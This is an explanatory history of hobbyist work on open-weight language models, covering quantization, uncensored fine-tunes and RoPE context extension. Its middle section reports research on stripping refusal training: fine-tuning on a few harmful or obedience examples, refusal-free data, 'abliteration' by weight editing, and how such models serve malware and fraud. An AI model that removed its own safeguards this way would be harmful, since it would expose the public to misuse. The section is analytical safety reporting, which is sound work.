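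GPTQ's error measure, published in 2022, also includes the averages of products of different inputs, xᵢxⱼ, so GPTQ can make one weight's error cancel another's. The importance matrix drops those cross terms, so it takes less computation and is easier to combine with any format. People seem to have adopted it for these reasons. Qwen's documentation recommends it to users who find the quantization errors too high, and vLLM's *iMatrix Importance-Weighted Quantization* brings the same weighting to a program that companies use to run models on servers.

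### Why a few weights matter so much

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (November 2024), Mengxia Yu and colleagues found that deleting a single weight from the smallest LLaMA left it unable to write coherent text and reduced its benchmark scores to about the level of guessing. Deleting 7,000 other very large weights made little difference. The critical weight was in the down matrix of an early layer, one of the matrices Kawrakow had been giving extra bits since 2023.

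The group traced the effect to one huge number that this weight produces and later layers pass along. When they deleted the weight but put the number back by hand, the model recovered a little under half of its lost accuracy, so the number accounts for only part of the effect.

Protecting the super weight is probably too simple an explanation for why Kawrakow's recipe worked. When the scale depends on a block's largest weight, rounding preserves that weight well, like the 0.6 in Gerganov's example, but makes its neighbors less accurate. The group didn't find super weights in the value matrix, which Kawrakow considered even more sensitive. Kawrakow also said that the down matrix had become less important in newer models. Nobody seems to have tested why each part of his recipe helps.

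### DeepSeek-R1 and later tests

The best-known demonstration of storing different parts of a model with different numbers of bits came in January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released the weights of R1, its 671-billion-parameter reasoning model. Unsloth, a start-up run by two brothers, shrank R1 from 720 gigabytes to 131. R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means each token uses only a few of its many parallel sub-networks, called experts. The experts hold most of the model's weights. Unsloth reduced most of the experts to about 1.6 bits per weight and kept the more sensitive parts of the model at four or six.

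Unsloth tested the result by asking it to program the game Flappy Bird and scoring the code on ten points. The 131-gigabyte version averaged about 7, while a version of almost the same size that compressed every part of the model equally scored zero. One programming task is weak evidence of how good a general-purpose model is, but the difference between the two versions is unlikely to be due to chance.

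Kawrakow was unimpressed by the excitement. He said at FOSDEM that his own code for very low-bit formats already kept the attention matrices of such models at four bits, and that it had failed on R1 only because DeepSeek gave its matrices slightly different names. He said the fix was about three lines of code.

In *Quantitative Analysis of Performance Drop in DeepSeek Model Quantization* (May 2025), Enbo Zhao and colleagues at the telecommunications company China Unicom tested DeepSeek's models on a broader range of benchmarks. Q4_K_M lost little compared with the eight-bit originals. The standard three-bit mix did worse, but the group's own three-bit mix, which redistributed the bits among the matrices, came close to Q4_K_M on most tasks. These results confirmed that dividing the bits unevenly among matrices worked.

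Quantization increased error more in newer models than in those of early 2023. Plain 4.5-bit rounding had raised the smallest LLaMA's perplexity by about 0.2. For Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, the manual that Debian distributes with the program lists an increase of 0.47. In *New quantization types IQ2_K, IQ3_K, IQ4_K, IQ5_K*, ikawrakow reported much higher errors for Llama 3 than for any earlier model he had tried. He guessed that longer training had packed more information into each weight, leaving less that could be discarded. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024), by Tanishq Kumar and colleagues, supports this. They trained hundreds of small models and found that the more data a model of a given size was trained on, the more quantization degraded it.

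Compression can also change a model's behavior without changing its perplexity much. Abhinav Dutta and colleagues at Microsoft showed in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) that a compressed model can have nearly the same benchmark score as the original and still answer many individual questions differently, because its new mistakes and new correct answers balance out. Researchers began studying the security weaknesses of these file formats only after the formats were widely used.

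### Estimating what hardware a model needs

The memory a model needs, in bytes, is roughly its number of parameters times the bits per weight, divided by eight. On the day Meta announced LLaMA, someone could have assumed 16 bits per weight and concluded that the largest version needed two 80-gigabyte data-center cards. Two weeks later, it could run on a laptop with 64 gigabytes of memory. Any estimate of how many people could misuse the model would have been far too low if it was based on the two-card requirement.

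Running large models on home computers was much easier to foresee than step-by-step prompting. GPTQ and the paper on four-bit precision were public before Meta announced LLaMA, so an assessor could have divided the model's memory requirement by about four on the day of release. But nobody could have learned from a paper that one programmer would turn the result into convenient software within a week of the leak.

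Most of the memory saving can also be made only once. Going from 16 bits to four cuts memory use by three-quarters, while going from four to two can save at most half of what remains, with a much greater loss of quality. Some developers already make the first reduction before releasing their models. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K2.6 in four-bit form, and the matching version in *Kimi K2.6 GGUF* still takes up 544 GiB.

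Moonshot's later Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. The smallest version in *Kimi K3 GGUF* is 503 GiB, even after the packager removed some of the experts and cut the rest to between one and two bits per weight. Very few home computers have that much memory. On a short test of 12 passages, a 553 GiB version had a perplexity of 1.88, compared with 1.35 for the nearly lossless version. The best open models have grown faster than compression has shrunk them, so the old assumption that only organizations can run them is closer to the truth than it was in 2023. It is still a poor assumption for the many smaller models that now outperform the original LLaMA.

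Safety test results for a full-precision model may not apply to the compressed version that people run. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024), by Junyuan Hong and colleagues, compared models before and after compression on tests of qualities such as toxicity, privacy and fairness. Four-bit versions mostly behaved like the originals, but three-bit versions could be considerably worse.

Quantization reduced the hardware needed to modify models as well as to run them. With QLoRA, Dettmers and colleagues fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on a single GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory. They stored the original weights in four bits, left them unchanged, and trained a small set of additional weights. Hobbyists later used quantized models to experiment with repeating layers.

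## Uncensored fine-tunes, 2023 to 2026

The LLaMA models that leaked in March 2023 only predicted text, and Meta had not trained them to refuse requests. But the chatbots that researchers and hobbyists built from them that spring, such as Alpaca, Vicuna and WizardLM, did refuse, often in ChatGPT's style. *Uncensored Models*, a May 2023 blog post by Eric Hartford, explained where the refusals came from and how to avoid them.

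### Refusals copied from ChatGPT

Developers turned LLaMA into a chatbot by fine-tuning it on a large set of questions and answers. The cheapest way to get the answers was to ask ChatGPT. ChatGPT refused some of the questions, and the new model learned from those refusals when to refuse and how to word it.

Hartford gave an example from WizardLM's training data. A user asks for help with a word puzzle in which a spy hides "MEET ME TONIGHT" in a list of quotes about success. The recorded answer is a refusal to help with espionage.

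To fix this, Hartford left out as many refusals and slanted answers as possible, then trained LLaMA on the rest the same way WizardLM had been trained. He released versions with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters. He wasn't the first to try this, since he adapted a script that others had written to filter Vicuna's data. He offered little evidence beyond one request for insults, which ChatGPT declined, and a promise that his model would be "much more compliant".

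*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), published the same month, gives his diagnosis some indirect support. The researchers fine-tuned the largest LLaMA on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, only 13 of which showed the model declining all or part of a request. The fine-tuned model responded safely to 80 percent of 30 sensitive prompts, including six of the ten with malicious intent. A chatbot can apparently learn to refuse from very few examples, though it is hard to tell how much those 13 contributed without results for a version trained on none of them.

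### Hartford's reasons and the objections

Hartford accepted that a public chatbot should refuse to explain how to make bombs, and thought OpenAI's choices were "pretty good" for general purposes. He had four reasons for wanting other models as well:

- ChatGPT's refusals reflected American culture and law and, in his view, a liberal bias. Other countries, religions and political parties should be able to have models of their own.
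- Refusals got in the way of legitimate uses, such as writing a novel with an evil character, erotic role-play, or satisfying one's curiosity.
- A program on his own computer should do what he asked, as his toaster did.
- Anyone who wanted to add different rules needed a model without any to start from.

He later put the last point in more practical terms, telling 404 Media for *Andreessen Horowitz Funds ‘Uncensored’ AI* that whoever ran a service should be responsible for alignment, so that a Catholic charity and Planned Parenthood could each have a suitable model. This is probably his best argument, because a crime novelist and a school do need different rules, but anyone who downloads the file can also choose to have no rules.

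The toaster comparison is weaker, because it covers only risks that owners take for themselves. Hartford asked GPT-4 for a rebuttal and published it in *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*. The rebuttal argued that an AI model, unlike a toaster, can affect many other people, and that hate groups would get their models too. GPT-4 then wrote a defense at his request, arguing that the law should punish misuse instead of restricting the tool. Hartford saw some validity on both sides but called his own argument "stronger and, of course, correct".

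Others worried about propaganda. In July 2023 the New York Times reported fears that unrestricted chatbots would spread abuse material, hate and lies. According to a summary by the First Amendment Coalition, the psychologist Gary Marcus warned that it was easy to retrain such a model to tell a chosen story in endless variations.

A reader of Hartford's post asked how a program could recognize biased answers, which are harder to spot than refusals, and whether deleting them would just substitute Hartford's own bias. 404 Media later asked two of the models why some races have lower IQs than others. The answer from the uncensored WizardLM was that there was "some evidence" for a reason, while the answer from Dolphin, a later Hartford model, was that no valid evidence linked race and intelligence. These answers suggest that the reader's concern was fair, since leaving out refusals had not made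 the models neutral or even consistent with each other.

### Leaving refusals out and taking them out

People use "uncensored" for the results of two kinds of work. Hartford's first WizardLM models started from the original LLaMA, so he had no refusal training to undo. Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, also came in a chat version that Meta had trained extensively to refuse harmful requests. Uncensoring that version means undoing that training.

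*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of uncensored models, distinguishes three ways developers make them. Some train a model on data without refusals, some train it on deliberately harmful material, and others take a model that refuses and edit its weights without further training.

A model that never had refusal training won't necessarily answer everything. According to the description of a later Hartford release, cognitivecomputations' *WizardLM-1.0-Uncensored-Llama2-13b*, LLaMA had "inherent ethical beliefs", so no version could be truly uncensored. "Beliefs" here loosely means patterns learned from ordinary text, but measurements also show that some resistance remains. In one test, the smallest Llama 2 without chat training gave harmful answers to 69 percent of the harmful requests, though some of the other 31 percent may have been poor answers instead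 of refusals.

Hartford had shown that a developer could avoid copying ChatGPT's refusals. His work did not show whether a company's own refusal training would survive once other people could change the weights. That case is harder, and it matters more for judging the risk of a release.

### How little training it takes

Qi, Zeng and colleagues tested this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (October 2023). They used the smallest Llama 2 chat model and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI's customers could fine-tune over the internet without seeing its weights. The researchers gave each model 330 harmful requests in 11 categories before and after fine-tuning, and GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness.

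The table shows the percentage of answers with the worst rating. Alpaca and Dolly are ordinary collections of instructions and answers that many developers used.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | After | Llama 2 chat, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8 | 88.8 | 0.3 | 50.0 |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8 | 91.8 | 0.3 | 80.0 |
| 10 harmless examples that taught obedience | 0 | 87.3 | 0 | 72.1 |
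| Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 | 0.6 | 12.1 |

The starting figures differ because each dataset came with its own standing instructions to the model. For the obedience examples, the table gives the highest result among several training lengths.

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than 20 cents, and OpenAI's screening of training data did not stop it. Better screening might have blocked the harmful examples, since GPT-4 identified all of them when the researchers asked it to rate them. However, GPT-4 did not flag the obedience examples.

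The Alpaca and Dolly results are more worrying in one respect, because nobody had chosen that data to weaken the models. A hobbyist could fine-tune a chat model on ordinary questions and share it without realizing that it now refused less often. The researchers suggested that the model might be forgetting its earlier training, or that learning to be more helpful might conflict with refusing. Their experiment did not distinguish between these explanations.

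Adding 100 examples of refusals to the 100 harmful training examples lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 91.8 to 23.0 percent, still far above the original 1.8 percent. A company can require this when it controls the fine-tuning, but not when people have already downloaded the weights.

The experiment used a small Llama model, but the same method also worked on larger ones. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) cites a team that removed most of the protections from a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200.

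### Why refusal training comes off so easily

An overlapping group offered an explanation in June 2024. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argued that refusal training mainly changes how an answer begins. The chat version of Llama 2 began 96 percent of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Even a model without refusal training is likely to continue those words with a refusal, because text that starts that way usually does.

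The researchers checked this with models that had no refusal training. They supplied the opening words of a refusal and let the model finish the answer. The most effective opening cut the share of harmful answers from 68.6 to 2.1 percent for the base Llama 2 model and from 85.4 to 1.0 percent for Google's base Gemma model. Those few words produced most of the effect of safety training without changing the weights.

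They also compared the probabilities that the trained and untrained versions gave to each token of a harmful answer. These probabilities differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that. If the chat version's answer had already started harmfully, it often continued that way, and a longer harmful start raised the rate of harmful answers from near zero to over 50 percent. This also helps explain why some jailbreaks in Wei and colleagues' tests worked by controlling the opening of the answer.

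Fine-tuning on harmful examples changed the first few tokens of Llama 2's answers most. Two small updates to the weights raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5 to 22.4 percent, and six raised it to 87.9 percent. The updates did not have to teach the model much, because they mostly had to change how its answers began.

Two experiments support this explanation. Starting the reply with the opening words of a refusal made a model without safety training safer, and training a model to return to a refusal after a harmful start made it more resistant to several attacks. The group also reduced the damage from fine-tuning by limiting how much it could change the first tokens of a reply, but anyone with the weights can fine-tune without that limit.

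Later work has extended refusal training deeper into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged form of training that made the tokens of unsafe answers less likely almost everywhere in the response. Its measure of this suppression between positions 20 and 100 was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard training. The models became better at resisting attacks that supply the start of the answer, but this is a different test from fine-tuning, where an attacker can keep changing the weights.

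### Whether fine-tuning only sets style

The LIMA paper proposed a broader version of the same idea, which it called the superficial alignment hypothesis. It suggested that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in its original training, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it which style and format to use with people. Hartford made a similar assumption when he told 404 Media that "the information is already in the base model".

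To test the hypothesis, Zhou and colleagues compared their model, trained on 1,000 examples, with other chatbots on 300 prompts. People judged its answers equal to or better than those of GPT-4 43 percent of the time and those of Google's Bard 58 percent of the time. It also beat a LLaMA model of the same size trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. The quality and variety of the examples seemed to matter more than their number.

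This is good evidence that a chatbot doesn't need much fine-tuning, but weaker evidence that fine-tuning adds only style. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) points out that such studies showed how far superficial methods could go but did not fully validate the hypothesis. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues that words such as "knowledge" and "capabilities" are too vague to settle the dispute. Supporters had measured different things: how few examples a model needed, how few weights had to change, or how much a prompt could do.

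Training a model to refuse requests for malicious code may leave its existing ability to write that code in place. The results from both of Qi's groups support this narrower claim, which is enough for refusals whether or not fine-tuning can also teach new skills.

### A research finding that hobbyists adopted

Researchers explained one later method before hobbyists used it widely, the reverse of what happened with step-by-step prompting. In June 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that whether a model refuses depends largely on one direction in its internal activity. Hobbyists used the finding to make "abliterated" models, some of which are in Hitit and colleagues' collection of models for merging.

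Even so, most people could not apply the research directly. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) reports that uncensoring a model this way took some knowledge of its internals until late 2025, when an independent developer released a free program that automated the process. Before the release, about 89 uncensored models appeared on Hugging Face each month, not counting compressed copies. Over the next four and a half months, the average was about 338 a month. The number of accounts producing them grew from roughly 640 to at least 1,055.

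### Counting the models

The number of uncensored models depends heavily on the definition used. Lin and colleagues found 11,598 on Hugging Face by July 2025. They started from models whose status they knew and used software to trace which others shared those models' weights or training data. Sokhansanj searched for words such as "uncensored" and "roleplay" and found 8,608 model pages by September 2025. 10a Labs counted 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies, as well as some merges and datasets, for the period from January 2024 to early March 2026.

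The download figures are even further apart. Lin and colleagues give an average of 15,461 downloads per model, or about 179 million in total. But their list includes models that had few safeguards to begin with and that nobody had uncensored. Seven ordinary releases from the French company Mistral and from EleutherAI account for about 73 million of those downloads. Sokhansanj's total of 43.1 million probably covers models closer to what most people mean by "uncensored". It is slightly more than the 38.4 million downloads of one popular Qwen model. Neither total counts users, since one person may download the same file many times.

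Home quantization has made these models easier to use and harder to withdraw. More than half of Sokhansanj's collection was in GGUF, the llama.cpp format. Three accounts made 52 percent of the compressed copies that 10a Labs found. One of those accounts, with 936 copies, later disappeared from Hugging Face, but copies of the models remained elsewhere.

Hartford's models still account for a large share of the applications built on uncensored models. 10a Labs found 1,643 projects on GitHub that used or recommended an uncensored model, and 30 percent of them used Hartford's Dolphin. The main reason was convenience, because Ollama, a popular program for running models at home, offered Dolphin in its standard catalog. By then Hartford's work was only partly amateur. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had paid for the computing behind Dolphin, and the company Venice.ai later commissioned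 a version.

### What the models do, and the evidence of harm

An uncensored model differs from its original mainly in how often it complies with unsafe requests. Sokhansanj gave 50 such requests to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. On average, the modified models complied with 80.0 percent of them and the unmodified models with 19.2 percent. Some modified models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as models five times their size.

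Lin and colleagues tested 84 uncensored models and 22 ordinary ones on 55 requests and got a similar result. The uncensored models answered 69 percent of the time and the ordinary ones 23 percent. The uncensored models complied most often with requests for malicious code, doing so 89 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for the ordinary ones.

These measures show how willing a modified model is to answer, not whether it knows more than its original or whether its instructions would work. Training on harmful material could add some knowledge, but removing refusals alone gives a model no new facts about weapons or computer security. The original model's ability therefore sets a rough upper limit on what most of these versions can do, and the original's refusals reveal little about that limit. Partly for this reason, some developers now test altered versions before releasing a model's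 weights.

A weak uncensored model can still be useful to a criminal who combines it with a better one. Sokhansanj cites researchers who got basic malware from an uncensored model and then used a more capable model, one with safeguards, to refine it into ransomware.

Clear evidence shows that people offer these models for harmful purposes. 10a Labs classified 411 of the 1,643 GitHub projects, or 25 percent, as explicitly malicious, meaning they were for hacking, fraud, malware or similar uses. It used an AI model to sort the projects and did not have people check the model's accuracy. Many of the remaining projects were general chatbots or tools for processing documents. The 1,643 projects had about 11,600 stars in all, an average of about seven each, so most had probably attracted little attention.

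Lin's group also examined 188 commercial web applications and found that 52 used uncensored models, mostly for erotic role-play, unrestricted chat or hacking help. One reportedly had more than 14,000 active users. Some of the role-play sexualized children. On three underground criminal forums, the researchers found 32 listings related to uncensored models, including advice from experienced users on building cheap alternatives to commercial criminal chatbots.

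The number of frauds or attacks caused by these models is much harder to establish. A listing shows that somebody wanted to sell or share a tool, and a malicious project shows what its developer intended. Neither identifies a victim or shows that the crime would have failed with an ordinary chatbot or without AI.

The evidence is more direct for image tools. For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics monitored requests to image applications on Hugging Face, including some it had set up itself. It found that 73 percent of the requests were sexual, and 83 percent of those sought to undress or otherwise sexualize a person. The intended harm is often clear from these requests. By contrast, someone who asks a text model at home for a convincing email may be planning a fraud or writing a novel, and the request usually never leaves their computer.

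## Longer context windows from a Reddit post, 2023 to 2026

In June 2023, hobbyists increased the amount of text a model could read at once, which was closer to adding an ability than removing refusals was. Meta had trained LLaMA on passages of up to 2,048 tokens, roughly 1,500 English words, and the models produced nonsense beyond that length. Four months after Meta announced them, anyone with the weights could raise the limit by editing a few lines of code. Two hobbyists and a team at Meta published the main ideas within about a week, mostly with code and test results, so this case is easier to reconstruct than the others.

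### How a model keeps track of word order

The attention step in each layer moves information between tokens. It computes two lists of numbers for each token, a query and a key, and multiplies one token's query by another token's key. The larger the result, the more information the first token takes from the second. This calculation ignores word order, so the model needs another way to represent it.

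LLaMA uses rotary position encoding, which Su Jianlin and colleagues introduced in 2021. Each query or key in LLaMA has d = 128 numbers, which the model treats as 64 pairs. A pair can be pictured as a clock hand, and the model turns the hand further for each later position in the text. Counting from 0, pair i turns by

θᵢ = b^(−2i/d)

radians per token, where the base b is 10,000. Pair 0 turns 57 degrees per token and goes all the way around in about six tokens. Pair 63 would need about 54,000. When the model compares two tokens, only the difference between their angles counts, so the result depends on how far apart they are and not on where they stand in the text.

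Over 2,048 tokens in training, the fast pairs pass through every angle many times, but 23 of the 64 pairs never complete a full turn, and pair 63 turns less than 14 degrees. In a longer text, these slow pairs reach angles that did not occur in training.

In *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023) found that the smallest LLaMA's perplexity on books rose from 7.20 at 2,048 tokens, the length it was trained on, to more than 1,000 at 4,096. The model could fail a question at token 3,000 even if the answer was at token 2,900, so the problem was not just forgetting the oldest text. The researchers, who worked at Meta, pointed out that an attention score is a sum of 64 waves. Training keeps that sum reasonable at distances up to 2,048 tokens, but nothing controls it further out. When they fitted such a sum to random points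 within the trained range, it stayed between about −1 and 1 in that range but could exceed 8,000 outside it.

Fine-tuning the model on longer texts, the obvious remedy, hardly worked. After more than 10,000 training steps, the usable length had grown from 2,048 to 2,560 tokens.

### The last week of June 2023

A hobbyist called kaiokendev had run into the same problem while training SuperHOT, an add-on for LLaMA. Several fixes failed, including using random or shifted positions. Then a talk by the researcher Ofir Press suggested that the model might have memorized particular positions without learning what distance means. To test this, kaiokendev restarted the position count from 0 after every 2,048 tokens, and the model stayed coherent past 3,000 tokens. Giving several neighboring tokens the same position worked better.

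The final version took one line of code. It multiplied every position by 1/4, so that token 8,000 got position 2,000, which was within the range the model was trained on. Kaiokendev had no theory for choosing 1/4, but had noticed that OpenAI kept lengthening its context windows by a factor of four. After fine-tuning with the compressed positions, SuperHOT could handle 8,192 tokens.

These notes were online by June 25. On June 27, kaiokendev added that Meta had found the same thing. Chen and colleagues had heard about SuperHOT just before releasing their paper, which describes it as concurrent work. They called their method Position Interpolation. It replaces position m with m/s, where s is the new context length divided by the old one.

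Chen and colleagues at Meta ran a much more thorough test, extending models with up to 65 billion parameters to as many as 32,768 tokens on 32 to 128 data-center graphics cards. The smallest LLaMA reached a perplexity of 6.95 at 8,192 tokens after only 1,000 training steps, compared with 7.69 after 10,000 steps of ordinary fine-tuning. They also proved that attention scores at the new in-between positions must stay fairly close to those at the neighboring whole-number positions. Their limit was about 600 times tighter than the known limit for arbitrary distances.

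Within days, another pseudonymous user, bloc97, posted an improvement on Reddit, titled *NTK-Aware Scaled RoPE allows LLaMA models to have extended (8k+) context size*. Compressing all positions by four reduces the fastest rotation in the position encoding from 57 to 14 degrees per token, and bloc97 argued that this makes it hard for the model to tell the order of nearby tokens. The post proposed changing the base b instead, which took three lines of code and no fine-tuning. The evidence was a graph of the smallest LLaMA's perplexity on 40 long prompts from a collection of government reports.

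For fun, bloc97 also pasted almost all of Meta's paper, about 6,200 tokens, into a 30-billion-parameter chatbot and asked questions about it. The chatbot correctly answered that the researchers had trained for 1,000 steps, but it produced a meaningless formula when asked about the factor of 600. bloc97 had no way to fine-tune a model and wrote, "I just derived this formula during lunch and experimented with it."

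Another Reddit user, emozilla, soon suggested adjusting the stretch as the text grows. A short prompt then runs on the unmodified model, and the stretch increases only once the text passes the original limit.

The llama.cpp contributor jxy submitted *Implement customizable RoPE*, code that let users set both the base and the compression. Georgi Gerganov liked it but wanted to wait, because new techniques were "popping up by the hour". He merged it on July 15.

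### Deriving the new base

bloc97 wanted the slowest pair to slow down by the full factor s, as in Position Interpolation, and the fastest pair to stay as it was. Changing the base can do both. Pair 0 turns by b⁰, which is 1 radian whatever the base, so it takes care of itself. The slowest pair has i = d/2 − 1 and turns by b^(−(d−2)/d). The new base b′ therefore has to satisfy

b′^(−(d−2)/d) = b^(−(d−2)/d) / s

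Solving for b′ gives

b′ = b × s^(d/(d−2))

For LLaMA, with d = 128 and a fourfold extension, the exponent is 128/126 and b′ is about 40,890. The pairs in between slow down by intermediate amounts, as these speeds in degrees per token show.

| Pair | Original | Position Interpolation | New base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fastest) | 57.3 | 14.3 | 57.3 |
| 32 | 0.573 | 0.143 | 0.283 |
| 63 (slowest) | 0.0066 | 0.0017 | 0.0017 |

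The compromise causes a problem for pairs in the middle of the range. In training, pair 50 turned by at most 88 degrees. With the new base it turns about a third as fast, but the text is four times longer, so by token 8,192 it has turned 117 degrees, 29 more than it ever did in training.

In practice, the formula therefore overstated the extension. jxy estimated that a base of 40,000 extended the usable length about 2.6 times, to 5,300 tokens, rather than four times. bloc97 had evidently noticed this too, since the Reddit post used a setting of 8 in the formula, or a base of about 82,700, to get a fourfold extension.

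### The llama.cpp comparison

In July 2023, cebtenzzre compared the methods in *llama: implement YaRN RoPE scaling*, using a four-bit version of the smallest LLaMA without fine-tuning. The test used 8,192-token stretches of WikiText-2, a standard set of Wikipedia articles. Compressing positions by four gave a perplexity of 10.39, and the setting labeled bloc97's method gave 7.03.

The second figure comes from a run that combined a new base of 57,200 with positions multiplied by 0.75, as jxy had recommended. Another test, at 6,144 tokens, compared the two methods separately. A base of 60,000 with no compression scored 6.13, and compression alone scored 7.27. The run with the new base scored better in both tests, though by less in the one that separated the methods.

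Gerganov raised a more basic objection in the same discussion. More context should make the next word easier to predict, so a successful extension should lower perplexity. The model already scored about 5 to 6 at its normal length, so by that standard a score of 7.03 meant the longer text was still making its predictions worse.

### Positions as digits

Su Jianlin, the lead inventor of rotary encoding, wrote that these posts had forced a rethink of what the encoding meant. In *Transformer Upgrade Road*, an article on the blog kexue.fm, which Su runs, Su compared a position to a number written in digits.

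Suppose a model has learned to read three-digit numbers, one digit per input, and now has to handle numbers up to 2,000. Adding a fourth digit fails because that input never changed during training. Position Interpolation corresponds to halving every number, so 1,749 becomes 874.5 and the model reads 8, 7 and 4.5. This crowds only the last digit, where neighboring numbers now differ by a half. Another option is to write the numbers in base 16, so 1,749 becomes 6, 13 and 5. Three digits are still enough, neighbors still differ by 1, and the rules for deciding which of two numbers is larger stay the same. The model only has to handle digits slightly above 9.

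Rotary encoding resembles the way we find a digit of a number, by dividing by a power of the base and keeping the remainder. It divides the position by successive powers of a fixed number, and its rotations repeat as remainders do. By this analogy, a fourfold extension needs a base of 4 × 10,000 = 40,000, almost exactly what bloc97's formula gives.

Su tested the methods on a small model trained on 512-token texts. At that length it predicted 49.4 percent of next tokens correctly. At 4,096 tokens, with no further training, it got 23.2 percent right unmodified, 13.5 percent with Position Interpolation and 39.3 percent with the new base.

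Su later devised ReRoPE, an alternative that keeps nearby distances exact and treats everything beyond a fixed window as equally far away. On a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, it beat the new base at both lengths tested beyond the training length. But ReRoPE slows the model because it has to compute attention twice, while changing the base adds no computation.

### YaRN

At the end of August 2023, the two Reddit users published a paper, *YaRN*, under their own names, Bowen Peng (bloc97) and Jeffrey Quesnelle (emozilla). Both now gave their affiliation as Nous Research, a group that builds open models. Their co-authors were Honglu Fan, of EleutherAI and the University of Geneva, and Enrico Shippole. *YaRN* described the methods that had so far existed only in posts and code, and added two improvements.

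The first, which they called "NTK-by-parts", replaces the single change of base with a rule for each pair. It depends on how many full turns the pair makes within the original context window:

- If a pair makes more than 32 turns, leave it alone. It tells the model the order of nearby tokens.
- If it makes less than one turn, slow it by the full factor s, so that it never reaches an unfamiliar angle.
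- In between, blend the two.

According to EleutherAI, this rule also first appeared in public as a proposed code change, not in a paper.

The second improvement multiplies all attention scores by a constant slightly above 1, which concentrates the model's attention on fewer tokens. The group found the constant by trying values and fitting a curve to the best ones. YaRN combines the two improvements.

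The ablations compare four methods on the smallest LLaMA, with its context window extended 16-fold to 32,768 tokens. They measure perplexity on long mathematical documents, where the unmodified model scores 4.05 at 2,048 tokens.

| Method | Untrained, 2,048 | Untrained, 32,768 | 400 steps, 2,048 | 400 steps, 16,384 | 400 steps, 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position Interpolation | over 100 | over 100 | 5.70 | 3.97 | 3.57 |
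| New base | 5.23 | over 10 | 4.39 | 3.21 | 8.49 |
| By parts | 6.04 | over 10 | 4.14 | 3.12 | 2.81 |
| YaRN | 4.61 | 3.45 | 4.19 | 3.09 | 2.77 |

YaRN differs from the by-parts method only in the constant. Without training, the constant makes a large difference at full length, but it makes almost none after 400 steps of training, apparently because the model can learn to sharpen its own attention.

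The table also shows that, after fine-tuning, bloc97's original method did better than Position Interpolation at 2,048 and 16,384 tokens and failed only at the very end of the range. Many people at the time believed that the method worked poorly after fine-tuning. cebtenzzre wrote in July that models fine-tuned with it did not converge, and Peng and colleagues say that it does worse than Position Interpolation, despite their own figures. Unfamiliar angles in the middle pairs would produce this pattern of results, and a larger base would probably have fixed the failure.

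Stretching a model this far somewhat weakened its ordinary abilities. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the smallest LLaMA's score fell from 35.7 percent to 30.0 percent with YaRN and to 25.9 percent with Position Interpolation, about what guessing would give. Llama 2, which started with a window of 4,096 tokens, lost less with YaRN, between 1.3 and 3.9 points depending on the model's size and the amount of stretching.

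YaRN's first results in llama.cpp were poor until Quesnelle found and fixed two bugs in the new code. Llama 2 with no extra training then scored 6.60 at 16,384 tokens with YaRN, compared with 54.5 with Position Interpolation (lower is better). Peng had predicted that combining YaRN with a changed base could only worsen the results, but in llama.cpp the combination scored 5.89.

### Whether the theory explained the trick

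The NTK in the title of bloc97's post stands for neural tangent kernel, a mathematical description of how very wide neural networks learn. In 2020, Matthew Tancik and colleagues used it to show why a network that receives a plain coordinate, such as a position in an image, is slow to learn fine detail. Converting the coordinate into waves of many frequencies solves the problem. bloc97 saw that rotary encoding does much the same with a token's position, and concluded that slowing all the waves would lose fine detail.

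This is a good analogy, but the theory did not produce the formula. Su asked bloc97 about the derivation and reported that bloc97 had matched the two ends of the range, using the kernel results as intuition. bloc97 also accepted that any scheme would work if it spared the fast pairs and slowed the slow ones. Su reached nearly the same base from an argument about digits that involved no kernel. The theory also concerns how networks learn, whereas the Reddit post was surprising because the model needed no further training.

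The practical claim, that a model needs its fast rotations intact, is much better supported. Position Interpolation slows those rotations, and at a factor of 16 it ruined a model that had no further training, even on texts of normal length. Changing only the base left the model usable on the same texts. This comparison is nearly a direct test of the claim, although the two methods also treat the pairs that rotate at middle speeds differently.

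Researchers were slow to look inside the models for a fuller answer. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues wrote in *Understanding the RoPE Extensions of Long-Context LLMs* that few of the many studies extending rotary encoding had tried to show comprehensively how the extensions work.

### How high the base has to be

Most of these methods are meant to make a model handle long texts by avoiding angles that were absent from its training. Men, Xu and colleagues showed in *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) that avoiding those angles is not enough. They fine-tuned Llama 2 with a base of only 500, which makes all the hands turn fast enough to pass through every angle during training. Perplexity stayed low even at 128,000 tokens, but the model could not find a piece of information in a text of 1,000 tokens.

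Their explanation is about telling relevant tokens from irrelevant ones. Under simplifying assumptions, they proved that a token's average preference for a similar token over a random one, at distance m, is proportional to

cos(mθ₀) + cos(mθ₁) + … + cos(mθ_(d/2−1))

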